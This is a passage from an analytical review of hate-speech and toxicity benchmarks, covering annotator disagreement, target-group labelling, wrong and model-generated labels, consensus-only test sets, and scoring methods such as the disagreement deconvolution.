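Both identity and experience affected how much people flagged. Those who had been attacked flagged more, while those who had seen others attacked flagged less, perhaps because they had grown used to it. A panel that matched the population by age, sex and race could therefore still be unusually strict or lenient. Some of the largest differences were between groups that benchmark makers rarely balance in their panels, such as religious and non-religious people.

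*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on annotation, cites work in which using a different "jury" of annotators changed 14% of toxicity decisions. It also argues that measures of agreement give dataset makers an incentive to remove annotators who disagree with the others.

Recruitment rules can narrow whose judgments the labels represent before labelling begins. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited by country of residence alone, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to be citizens who were born and lived in the country. This fits their aim of recording how each dialect community judges sexism, but the labels no longer represent everyone who reads Arabic comments in those countries.

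The choice of annotators affects some models' scores more than others. On the Moroccan test comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter annotators 83–85% of the time, but with the most lenient one only 73% of the time. For small Arabic models trained on the dataset, agreement varied by at most three percentage points across the same annotators.

Religious advice accounts for some of Terra's disagreement with the majority. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that Terra wrongly labelled sexist and the small models labelled correctly. Of these, 35 told women how to dress or behave on religious grounds, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 not sexist. Annotators with different religious views might have labelled such comments sexist, as Terra did.

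Annotators labelled 49% of the Moroccan comments sexist by majority vote, compared with 35% of the Egyptian ones. The study can't show whether national culture affects the labels, because each group labelled only comments in its own dialect, so the difference could come from either the comments or the annotators. Having both groups label the same comments would help to settle this, if they understood each other's dialects well enough.

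### Giving more weight to the targeted group

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of the group a text may harm are usually well placed to judge it, because they are the most affected and tend to know more about the harms their group faces. Majority vote can hide their judgment because they are often a small share of annotators. For example, if 5% of annotators are Muslim, about 86% of random panels of three will have no Muslim member, and fewer than 1% will have a Muslim majority.

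A panel that includes a member of the targeted group can still outvote that person. Each of Bazaid and Zubiaga's panels had two men and one woman, so the men could overrule the woman on whether a comment was sexist towards women.

Fleisig and colleagues built a system to estimate how the targeted group would rate a text when few of its members had rated it. One model predicts which group the text is about, and another predicts how particular annotators would rate it from their demographic details and survey answers. They trained the second model on ratings collected by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. However, the system identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 texts the researchers checked.

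For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Each post had three in-group annotators, who belonged to the group it was about, and three out-group annotators, who did not. A language model wrote the original posts, and another added surrounding conversation to many of them.

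Annotators from the targeted group (in-group) and annotators from outside it (out-group) disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Out-group annotators more often flagged posts that in-group annotators considered harmless, particularly posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, they more often failed to flag posts that in-group annotators considered harmful. Giving more weight to the targeted group's labels therefore doesn't always mean removing more posts.

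This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that LGBTQ+ people flag more comments than others do, because the two studies asked different questions. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked people for their own view of comments on many subjects. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so out-group annotators had to guess how others would feel.

Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small Llama model on different labels and tested each version on 669 posts, using the in-group's labels as the correct answers.

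| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

They conclude that in-group labels may be a more reliable signal for training. But training on in-group labels beat training on combined labels by only 0.3 percentage points, or about two posts, which could easily be chance. It beat training on out-group labels by about 19 posts. A model trained on in-group labels also has an advantage when the test uses labels from the same source. The experiment therefore shows that out-group labels are an imperfect substitute for the in-group's opinion, but it gives almost no reason to exclude out-group annotators from a combined vote. The combined labels also draw on six people instead of three, which may make up for including out-group annotators.

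### Objections to target-group labels

Labels from three members of a group can be noisy. Agreement among the ModelCitizens annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha between .30 and .47 depending on the group. If annotators from a single population had an alpha of about .35 and flagged 40% of posts, the majorities of two random panels of three would disagree on roughly a fifth of the posts. Much of the 27.5% disagreement between groups could therefore come from using small panels. Differences in background seem to explain part of it, since the two sides' ratings differed significantly for most groups. Recruiting more in-group annotators for each post would reduce the noise, and comparing two panels from the same group would show how much remained.

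Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that one score for a group hides the range of opinion within it and overlooks people who belong to several groups. A majority vote among Muslim annotators, for example, can discard the views of a minority of Muslims, just as a majority vote among all annotators can. Fleisig and colleagues address this by predicting both a group's average rating and how much its members will disagree, so that a platform can send divisive texts to human moderators.

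Researchers can also group annotators by how they label instead of by who they are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people who tend to agree with each other and trains a model to predict the clusters' labels together. This approach did best on 18 of 40 datasets, which covered sentiment, emotion and hate speech in different languages. Majority vote consistently did worse than other methods on hate speech. Clustering by agreement doesn't require assuming that everyone in a demographic group thinks alike, but it doesn't identify whom a text harms.

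The most serious objection is that labelling can hurt the people who do it. If members of a targeted group judge more of the posts about their group, they have to read more abuse of people like themselves. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues warned participants that they might feel targeted or recall bad experiences, let them decline demographic questions and left out most of the worst comments. Suvarna and colleagues gave warnings and a mental health guide, and paid at least $16 an hour for sessions of under half an hour. Fleisig and colleagues point out that in some countries it may be unsafe for members of a persecuted group even to identify themselves.

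Dataset makers could reduce the burden by asking for in-group labels only on texts where those labels are likely to change the result. Predictions like those of Fleisig and colleagues could help choose the texts. They also found that an annotator's race, social media use and view of whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details, so dataset makers could ask fewer intrusive questions. But someone still has to read the difficult posts, and leaving out the worst ones, as Kumar, Kelley and colleagues did, makes a benchmark less useful for testing how models handle severe abuse.

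### Wrong labels

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong under its own rules, a model that makes no mistakes at all will score 95%.

In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in a test set of 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. Four annotators who knew the guidelines began by rechecking 91 comments, and all four considered the existing label wrong on five of them. From this, the researchers projected 78 to 96 wrong labels in the full set. That range is too narrow for such a small sample, and roughly 40 to 190 would be safer.

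GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified every comment, and those where its answer differed from the label were rechecked. Three annotators judged 313 comments independently, without seeing the existing labels. Their majority vote changed 201 labels, 137 of them from "not hate speech" to "hate speech".

However, the three annotators were unanimous on only 107 of the changes. The other 94 were decided by two votes to one, so a different panel might have reversed some of them. It would be safer to treat these 94 comments as contested than to assume that each change corrected an error.

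The new labels raised most models' scores. The F1 of OpenAI's moderation service rose from .49 to .60. The service flagged about 615 comments before the relabelling and 620 after it, so most of the gain probably came from the labels.

GPT-4o's gains are harder to interpret. With one worked example in the prompt, its F1 rose from .58 to .72, and its lead over a classifier trained for this task grew from 5 points to 10 on a score combining several metrics. But only labels that differed from GPT-4o's answers could change, so each change made a label match its answer, while wrong labels that already matched remained. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour GPT-4o. Its answers also changed between the two rounds of tests. With four examples in the prompt, it flagged about 445 comments in the first round and 640 in the second.

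A fairer check would also include a random sample of the labels that matched the model's. Another option is to run several unrelated models and recheck the comments where at least one model's label differs from the original.

### Labels written by models

Using language models to write the reference labels costs far less than using human labellers and spares people from reading abuse. Dong and colleagues did this for most of GMP. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used GPT-5-mini to label more than 16,000 generated texts as hateful, non-hateful or a refusal to answer.

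To test this model judge, the researchers had it label 7,838 texts from the original HateBench, which people had already labelled. It gave the same label to 86% of them. It called 748 texts hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and made the opposite error on 270. A benchmark that used its labels would therefore reward detectors that flag too much.

The judge's F1 against the human labels was .865. F1 stays the same if predictions and labels swap places, so a detector that matched the human labels perfectly would score only .865 against the judge's labels, while a copy of the judge would score 1. The judge's F1 was also uneven across groups, at .75 on texts about Asian people and .96 on texts about Christians, so using its labels to compare how well detectors protect different groups would be especially risky.

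Labels from a language model may also favour detectors that resemble it. OpenAI's newer moderation service had an F1 of .838 on the human-labelled texts, just behind the .844 of TweetHate, an open classifier. On the new texts, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled, the service came first with .891, and the next-best score was .835. The researchers suggest that this is because the service and the labels both relied on OpenAI models. The texts were different too, so the comparison doesn't prove it. The researchers had labelled 900 of the new texts themselves, and scoring every detector on those texts against both sets of labels would be a better test.

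Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a dataset of 791,283 texts in which a text counts as hateful if at least four of six models label it hateful. If each model were wrong on 14% of texts and their errors were independent, four or more would be wrong about the same text less than 1% of the time. If all six made the same errors, the combined label would still be wrong on 14% of texts.

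PersonaHate uses the four-vote rule because it gave the best F1 on HateXplain with the "offensive" class removed, so the rule may work less well on insults that fall just short of hate speech.

A model can also be told to judge as a member of a particular group would, which might help when in-group annotators are scarce. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) tested this with Llama and Qwen models and annotators from eight combinations of race and gender. Telling a model whose view to take usually brought its answers closer to that group's labels, but no single way of writing the prompt worked best for every group and model.

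Prompting models to take the view of Hispanic women failed. These women had labelled 65% of their texts offensive, the highest share of any group, but the prompted models tended to call fewer texts offensive. Combining the answers from four prompts gave the best results overall, but Atil and colleagues had to learn the combination from real labels from each group.

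## Leaving out the texts people disagree on

Because a majority vote treats close and unanimous decisions alike, some benchmark makers drop the texts with close votes and keep only the labels they trust most. A test set with no contested texts is a consensus-only test set. Models usually score higher on this kind of test set. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, accuracy rose from .86 to .95.

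### How contested texts leave a test set

The strictest filter keeps a text only if every annotator gave it the same label. Milder filters drop texts without a majority label, count "unclear" as a vote against both labels, or require a large majority. HateCheck's cases, for example, needed four votes out of five.

Paschalides and colleagues used two mild filters. They dropped HateXplain posts without a majority label, as Mathew and colleagues had done. In Measuring Hate Speech, they kept a comment only if more than half of all its annotators agreed on "yes" or on "no". This excluded comments with one "yes", one "no" and one "unclear", as well as comments whose only two annotators disagreed. The filter left 32,549 of the 39,565 comments in the corpus's public release.

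| Test data | Texts the filter drops | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Cases with fewer than four of five votes for the intended label, and others from the same templates | 4% |
| HateXplain | No majority | 5% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | No strict majority for "yes" or "no" | 18% |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic comments | Any disagreement (hypothetical) | 34% |
| HateXplain's test posts | Any disagreement (hypothetical) | 49% |

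The filters that Paschalides and colleagues used keep texts with two-to-one votes, so about half of their HateXplain test posts are still contested. Even a filter that requires unanimity can keep contested texts if there are few annotators. If 80% of people would call a text hateful, three randomly chosen annotators would all agree about it 52% of the time, and five would all agree 33% of the time.

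Filtering also changes the mix of texts. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five people label each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. They deliberately included many tweets likely to divide people, then estimated how annotators would have voted on the whole pool of 400,000 tweets. By their estimate, annotators would be unanimous on 74% of the tweets with a non-offensive majority but only 30% of those with an offensive majority. Keeping only unanimous tweets would lower the share of offensive ones from 11% to 5%.

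Models and people often agree on different texts, which is a problem for benchmark makers who could save money by using models to pick out the clear ones. Leonardelli and colleagues ran five classifiers on tweets before five people labelled each one. When all five classifiers called a tweet offensive, the people were unanimous only 33% of the time, and in 31% of cases most of them called it non-offensive.

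### The agreement gap in HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured how much a consensus-only test would hide. They trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain and calculated each one's agreement gap, the difference between its accuracy on unanimous test posts and its accuracy on contested ones.

The standard version learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, so a post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive counted as 67% hateful and 33% offensive. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to classify each post.

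| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | .691 | .691 | .688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | .801 | .802 | .826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | .579 | .577 | .545 |
| Agreement gap | .222 | .225 | .281 |
| Accuracy, contested posts with an offensive majority | .454 | .462 | .245 |
| Accuracy, posts split between hateful and offensive | .595 | .605 | .553 |
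| Average confidence when wrong on those posts | .710 | .648 | .495 |

The overall score is an average of the two groups, weighted by size. For the standard model:

(974 × .801 + 950 × .579) ÷ 1,924 = .691

The model's accuracy would be .80 on a consensus-only test, 11 points higher than on the full test and 22 points higher than on the posts such a test leaves out. The paper gives the test set size as 1,892, but its class counts add up to 1,924, and the overall score can be reproduced only with 1,924.

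The mix of classes explains about two of the gap's 22 points. Annotators disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful ones and 36% of normal ones, so offensive posts are overrepresented among the contested ones. If the contested posts had the same mix as the unanimous ones, the standard model's accuracy on them would still be only about .60.

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the boundary between hateful and offensive. On 405 of the 950 contested posts (42.6%), annotators chose only between those two labels. An even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would give 33%, so the disagreement is moderately concentrated at that boundary. On the other 545 posts, more than half of the total, at least one annotator called the post normal, so annotators disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive at all. The standard model did slightly worse on these posts (.567) than on the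 405 (.595).

Of the two alternative ways of training, soft labels barely changed the gap and separate outputs widened it. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the separate outputs can hide the minority views they were meant to preserve. The test also captures little of what a model learns from soft labels. If a model rates a post 55% hateful and 45% offensive, and two of three annotators called it offensive, the model's score doesn't reflect that it was nearly undecided.

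Training did affect the models' confidence. When the standard model was wrong about a post at the hateful-offensive boundary, its average confidence was .710, compared with .495 for the model with separate outputs. An average of .710 looks too high for a model that was right on only about 60% of boundary posts, especially since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

### Unreliable labels or poor judgment

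A model can judge contested posts well and still score low on them if many of their labels are wrong. Suppose every text has one right answer out of two, and each annotator independently gets it wrong 20% of the time. Three annotators would then disagree on 48% of texts, close to the rate in HateXplain. Their unanimous labels would be wrong only 1.5% of the time, but their two-to-one labels would be wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as a single annotator's.

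If a model were right on 80% of texts of both kinds and made its errors independently of the annotators, its measured accuracy would be .79 on unanimous texts and .68 on contested ones, a gap of 11 points. HateXplain has three classes and its posts vary in difficulty, so the example shows only that unreliable labels could account for a large part of the measured gap.

The standard model's errors also look less serious when compared with the annotators' individual votes. On 29% of contested posts, it gave the same answer as the outvoted annotator, which accounts for about seven in ten of its errors on those posts. Its accuracy of .579 is also not far below the .67 that one of the three annotators, chosen at random, would score.

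If the outvoted annotators had misread the posts, their votes would be little help in deciding how to judge those posts. Muhumuza and colleagues checked for this by comparing the words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. At the hateful-offensive boundary, 58% of pairs who chose different labels had an overlap of at least .5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was .586 for pairs with different labels and .568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

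This is evidence that annotators were not carelessly overlooking the offensive part of a post. However, many HateXplain posts contain a conspicuous slur, which even a hurried annotator would highlight before choosing almost at random between "hateful" and "offensive". The comparison also leaves out posts that any annotator labelled normal. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post are too few to tell whether an annotator who disagreed was applying a different standard or making a mistake.

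Leonardelli and colleagues provide stronger evidence that close votes contain information. They trained a classifier on 900 tweets labeled by three-to-two votes, then retrained it on the same tweets with random labels. Its average F1 on test tweets fell from .639 to .505. But training on 900 tweets with unanimous votes gave an F1 of .746, so the close votes were much less useful.

### What happens with prompted models

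All three BERT models learned from HateXplain's labels. A prompted language model might handle contested posts better because it doesn't have to learn one group's majority opinion from examples.

*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested three copies of GPT-4o on 171 Korean comments chosen because judging them required cultural knowledge. Each copy received background notes that GPT-4o had written using web searches. All three gave the same answer on 143 comments, and the table compares those answers with the majority label.

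| Korean annotators | Comments | GPT-4o right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 105 | 91 | 87% |
| Disagreed | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The gap is 32 points, but with so few comments the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 49. The table also leaves out the 28 comments on which the copies disagreed. Still, all three copies agreed on 38 comments that had divided Korean speakers, so agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence that a post is clear.

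Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a much larger test. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, they ran 12 language models on the 10,753 tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues had collected.

| Vote | Tweets | Accuracy of flagging nothing | Average of 12 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 81% | 87% | 94% |
| 4–1 | 3,156 | 65% | 71% | 81% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 55% | 57% | 60% |
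| All | 10,753 | 69% | 74% | 80% |

GPT-4o was right on 70% of all contested tweets, so its agreement gap was about 24 points, close to the standard BERT model's 22. Part of that gap arises because most unanimous tweets are non-offensive, so a program that flags nothing does well on them. GPT-4o beat that program by 13 points on unanimous tweets and 16 points on four-to-one votes, but by only 5 points on three-to-two votes.

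*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found the same decline with several models on these tweets. Lu and colleagues' models and Park and colleagues' GPT-4o belong to a generation that companies have since replaced, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that the pattern persists. It used texts that three people had labelled and compared 13 models with one person at a time. In the studies whose human labels were more reliable, the models' average agreement with that person was about .89 when the other two people agreed and .66 when they didn't.

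This comparison is fairer than one with a majority label because a text can count as clear even if the third person dissents. On texts that divided people, the models also disagreed more with each other, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Much of the gap is more likely due to ambiguous texts or instructions than to models failing to understand clear texts, because people would have little reason to disagree about clear texts.

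### The case for filtering

A consensus-only test is good at finding clear errors, so someone looking for those might reasonably leave out disputed posts. If a model calls a post harmless and every annotator called it hateful, the model is probably wrong. If only two of three annotators called it hateful, the same answer is much weaker evidence of a mistake.

Clearer labels also make it easier to compare models. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was 5.8 points more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version on tweets whose labels were unanimous, but only 2.8 points more accurate on tweets decided by a three-to-two vote. A test made up of close votes would need several times as many tweets to detect the difference as reliably.

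Filtering also suits a fixed, prescriptive policy, under which a dissenting vote may just be a misreading of the rules. Berlin and Swanda reviewed 91 conversations on which the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of models about the user's intent. They found that the annotators made systematic mistakes, such as filing a conversation under a related category like financial harm instead of applying the definition they were given. But an expert who knows the policy could correct such labels and keep the difficult cases in the test. Filtering would also miss any mistake that all the annotators made.

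Most posts are probably clear. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, cites Meta's statement that identifying violations is simple in most cases. Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that annotators would be unanimous on 69% of their pool of 400,000 tweets. They also had five people relabel part of the test set from OffensEval 2020, a competition for detecting offensive tweets, and found that all five agreed on 76% of those tweets without any filtering.

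The systems entered in that competition had an average F1 of .915 on unanimous tweets, .817 on four-to-one votes and .656 on three-to-two votes. Leonardelli and colleagues argue that the competition's high scores are largely due to the number of easy tweets, and call for more hard ones in test sets. Adding hard tweets would make weaknesses easier to measure, but it would also make the overall score less representative of the larger pool, because OffensEval's mix is already close to the researchers' estimate for that pool.

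Some of the older support for filtering out disputed texts concerns training data, not test data. Leonardelli and colleagues found that a classifier trained on 900 tweets whose annotators all agreed (F1 of .746) did as well as one trained on 2,700 tweets with all levels of agreement (.745). A developer can leave disputed texts out of the training data and still include them in the test.

### What a consensus-only test cannot show

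Borderline posts take up a good deal of moderators' time. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions on the same content. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of the actions. The share of comments in dispute is probably lower, since each disputed case involves at least two actions.

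In 87% of these disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. Other disputes arose because the content was hard to judge. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases with a stated reason, about twice its share of the undisputed ones, perhaps because moderators have to guess what the user intended. Language models also matched the final decision less often in disputed cases. A test set that leaves out disputed cases would therefore contain less trolling and overstate how well a model matches moderators' final decisions.

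Two models can look similar on clear posts and behave very differently on close ones. Lu and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores imply these rates of flagging:

| | Unanimous tweets flagged | Three-to-two tweets flagged | Accuracy on three-to-two tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 19% | 45% | – |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 76% | 57% |

The two models' flagging rates differ by 8 points on unanimous tweets and by 28 points on tweets with the closest votes. A platform that switched from one model to the other would change its policy on borderline posts, and a consensus-only test would show little of that change. Even measuring accuracy on the close votes would miss most of it, because GPT-4 flags more of the tweets that most annotators called offensive and also more of the others. Its flags agree more often with the annotators who were quickest to take offence.

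Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, argue that the best model for clear cases may not be the best for contested ones. They asked six video-capable models five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts on a German state election. On the two questions that people answered most consistently, including whether a post was political, the largest model in each of two families did best or nearly best. On whether a post was intolerant, which divided people more, the medium-sized models matched the proportions of human votes more closely.

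Ruiz and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about consensus-only tests than they seem. The researchers grouped questions, rather than posts, by whether people disagreed, so their "disagreement" results include posts whose intolerance was obvious to everyone. They also scored the two sets of questions with different metrics, so the results don't show how far any model's performance fell. The results do suggest that a platform shouldn't assume the largest model will best reflect a divided public.

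A consensus-only test also can't show whether a model is unsure when it should be. Suppose a model always reports 94% confidence and, like GPT-4o, is right on 94% of unanimous tweets and 60% of those decided by a three-to-two vote. Its confidence would match its accuracy on the unanimous tweets but be 34 percentage points too high on the close votes, which the test leaves out.

Lu and colleagues tried to measure this kind of overconfidence. They asked each model about each tweet at five temperature settings, which control how much randomness enters its answers, and treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence. Even on three-to-two votes, the models' answers were highly consistent, with a kappa above .75. This measure probably overstates the models' confidence, because at low temperatures a model tends to repeat its most likely answer even if another is almost as likely.

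*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that a model's confidence on Civil Comments can be higher for comments that people disagree about more. If a platform sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers, those reviewers could miss satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language.

### Reporting clear and contested texts separately

Benchmark makers can keep contested texts in the test set, label every text, record the votes and report a score for each level of agreement. Readers can then see how often a model is wrong on clear cases and how much its accuracy changes with agreement, and they can estimate an overall score for a different mix of texts. GPT-4o, for example, was 94% accurate on the unanimous tweets and 80% accurate on the full set, which has unusually many close votes. Reweighting its scores to match Leonardelli and colleagues' estimate of how often people would disagree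 in the larger pool gives an accuracy of about 87%.

Huang argues more broadly that platforms should treat easy and hard cases differently. In easy cases, a platform should aim for decisions that are accurate, fast and transparent. In hard ones, people may reasonably disagree about the right answer, so it matters more that the platform gives good reasons and lets users take part, for example by appealing. Huang adds that even in easy cases it matters who the errors harm, since a system that is 99.99% accurate would still be worrying if most of its mistakes affected LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

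On this view, a second accuracy score for contested posts would have limited use because it would still treat the majority's answer as correct. The share of contested posts that a model flags is easier to interpret because it measures how strict the model is without assuming which annotators were right. Reviewers could also read a sample of the model's explanations for those posts.

Annotators' votes are only a rough guide to which cases are hard in Huang's sense. Huang calls a case hard if its facts or context are complex, if the rules are vague or conflict, or if following a rule literally would defeat its purpose. For example, an American might read "William is such a Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch person might read it as an old wartime slur. Three American annotators could all call it harmless, and it would then pass a unanimity filter as an easy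 case.

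## Scoring a model against people who disagree

Suppose six of ten people call a comment toxic and a model removes it. Scored against the majority label, the model gets full credit, just as it would if all ten had agreed. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead score a model by the share of people who agree with its decision. The model here would score 60%, and no model could do better on this comment, because only four people would agree with leaving it up.

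Some of those ten votes may be slips, because people misread comments, lose concentration or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues therefore try to score a model against each annotator's stable opinion. They define this as the answer the person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times with no memory of their earlier answers.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues' main example is the Jigsaw toxicity task, a competition based on Civil Comments. Its annotators sometimes labelled the same comment more than once, which produced 100,696 repeat labels. The method has four steps:

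1. Group comments by the share of annotators who called them toxic, and measure how often people in each group contradicted themselves. For comments with 55–60% toxic votes, the rate r was .291.
2. Convert r into p, the chance that a single answer differs from the annotator's stable opinion. Two answers contradict each other when exactly one of them is a slip, so r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2. For r = .291, p is .176.
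3. Estimate s, the share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic". The observed share v includes people who hold that opinion and report it, and people who hold the opposite opinion and slip: v = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. Therefore s = (v − p) ÷ (1 − 2p). For six votes in ten, s = (.6 − .176) ÷ (1 − .352) = .65.
4. Draw ten labels per comment in these proportions and compare the model's decision with each one. A model that removes the comment agrees with about 65% of them.

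The correction makes majorities larger, because slips pull votes towards an even split. If v is smaller than p, the method sets s to zero. If one person in ten voted toxic and the slip rate for that group of comments were 12%, the method would discard that vote, even if it was the person's stable opinion.

### The .73 ceiling

The best published model for the Jigsaw task had a ROC AUC of .95 against the combined labels. Gordon and colleagues then evaluated a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label and so scores perfectly on the usual test.

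| Labels used to score the imaginary classifier | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable opinions, estimated from repeat labels | .734 | .774 | .494 |
| Stable opinions, estimated from similar annotators | .806 | .806 | .623 |
| Every vote as cast | .697 | .710 | .413 |

The third row uses a method for datasets without repeat labels. A program like a film recommender predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, and the method uses the program's error rate in place of p.

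The classifier's recall is only .494 because about half of the "toxic" opinions in the data concern comments that most people call harmless. Better technology can't fix this, because one decision about a comment can't satisfy people who disagree about it.

Gordon and colleagues describe these scores as the highest any classifier could reach. That is true of accuracy, since following the majority always matches the most opinions, but other classifiers can reach a higher ROC AUC. Suppose nobody calls 60 of 100 comments toxic, 40% of people call each of another 30 toxic, and 90% call each of the last 10 toxic. A classifier that follows the majority flags only the last 10 and has a ROC AUC of .71. One that also flags the 30 has .88, and a model that scores each comment by the share of people who call it toxic has .92.

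The same problem affects the result for a real model, built with a popular design from the competition. Its ROC AUC fell from .973 against majority labels to .726 against stable opinions. The first figure must come from the model's graded scores, because yes-or-no decisions with its recall of .827 could not exceed .91. The second figure is close to what yes-or-no decisions would give. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from replacing graded scores with yes-or-no decisions, rather than from disagreement. *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, compares .95 with .73 directly, which exaggerates the drop in the models' performance.

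Accuracy answers the original question more directly. Gordon and colleagues don't report it for toxicity, but their other figures imply that the majority's decision matches roughly nine in ten individual opinions, mainly because most comments are plainly harmless. For the tasks where they do report it, the ceiling set by disagreement varies widely, from 99.7% for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses to 79.5% for rating adult content and 62.6% for judging whether articles were credible.

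### What the ceiling assumes

The estimate of p assumes that people judge a repeated comment from scratch, so annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. The method also applies one slip rate to all comments with a similar split of votes. It counts every inconsistent answer as a slip, although a person who changes their answer might accept either decision.

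Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating the most frequent answer as the person's real opinion. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured from single votes and accuracy measured from those opinions, and only 36% of the corresponding gap in ROC AUC.

The ceiling also applies only to people like the annotators, judging comments under the same conditions. Civil Comments annotators saw each comment without the one it replied to. When 9,903 replies were later relabelled, annotators who could see the earlier comment labelled 1.2% toxic, while the original annotators had labelled 7.2% toxic. Some of the disagreement that looks lasting may come from missing context.

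Later research supports the general idea more than the exact number. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies a similar correction to emotion labels and finds that the ceiling varies substantially with the estimation method, as in the table above. Its remedy is to claim that a model reaches a given percentage of the ceiling only if this holds under the most conservative estimate. The metric also matters. The competition model reached 99% of the Jigsaw ceiling in ROC AUC but only 66% in precision, so it still had a lot of room to improve.

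### Other ways to score disagreement

Other methods keep the individual votes but reward different behaviour.

| Method | What earns the best score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | Giving the majority's answer |
| Accuracy against stable opinions | Giving the majority's answer, though the score stays below 100% |
| Distance from vote shares | Predicting how many people will object |
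| Error per annotator | Predicting each person's answer |
| Comparison with a held-out person | Giving the majority's answer |

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, a series of research competitions, score models by how far their predictions are from the annotators' vote shares. Their measures include the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed share for each class. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and a model predicts 90%, the distance is |.9 − .6| + |.1 − .4| = .6. Ruiz and colleagues use the Brier score, which squares the difference instead, giving (.9 − .6)² = .09 in this example. They obtained each model's predicted share by asking it the same question five times, so a model that gives the same answer every time can only predict 0% or 100%.

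With few annotators, the Manhattan distance can give a less accurate prediction a better score. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and three of them label it. A model that predicts 60% will be .46 away from the observed votes on average, while one that predicts 67% will be .42 away. The Brier score, where lower is also better, ranks the two correctly, with .080 for the first and .084 for the second.

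Rankings can change a lot under these metrics. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The team that ranked first against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th against vote shares. Its model isn't necessarily a worse moderator, because a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and two models can make identical decisions even if one predicts the votes much better. Predicted vote shares are more useful for choosing which posts people should review.

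In Bazaid and Zubiaga's own tests on Arabic comments, training on vote shares brought small models closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models still couldn't reliably identify which comments would divide people.

Error per annotator, which the shared tasks also use, is the share of a person's labels that a model predicts wrongly. A model that predicts the same label for everyone can't avoid errors when annotators disagree. If three annotators disagree on a third of the comments, any single label for one of those comments is wrong for at least one of them, so the lowest possible average error is about 11%. A model that predicts each person's labels separately could in principle reach zero, but it requires many labels from each person. This would be valuable for a filter that users adjust to their own taste, and less relevant to a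 platform that makes one decision for everybody.

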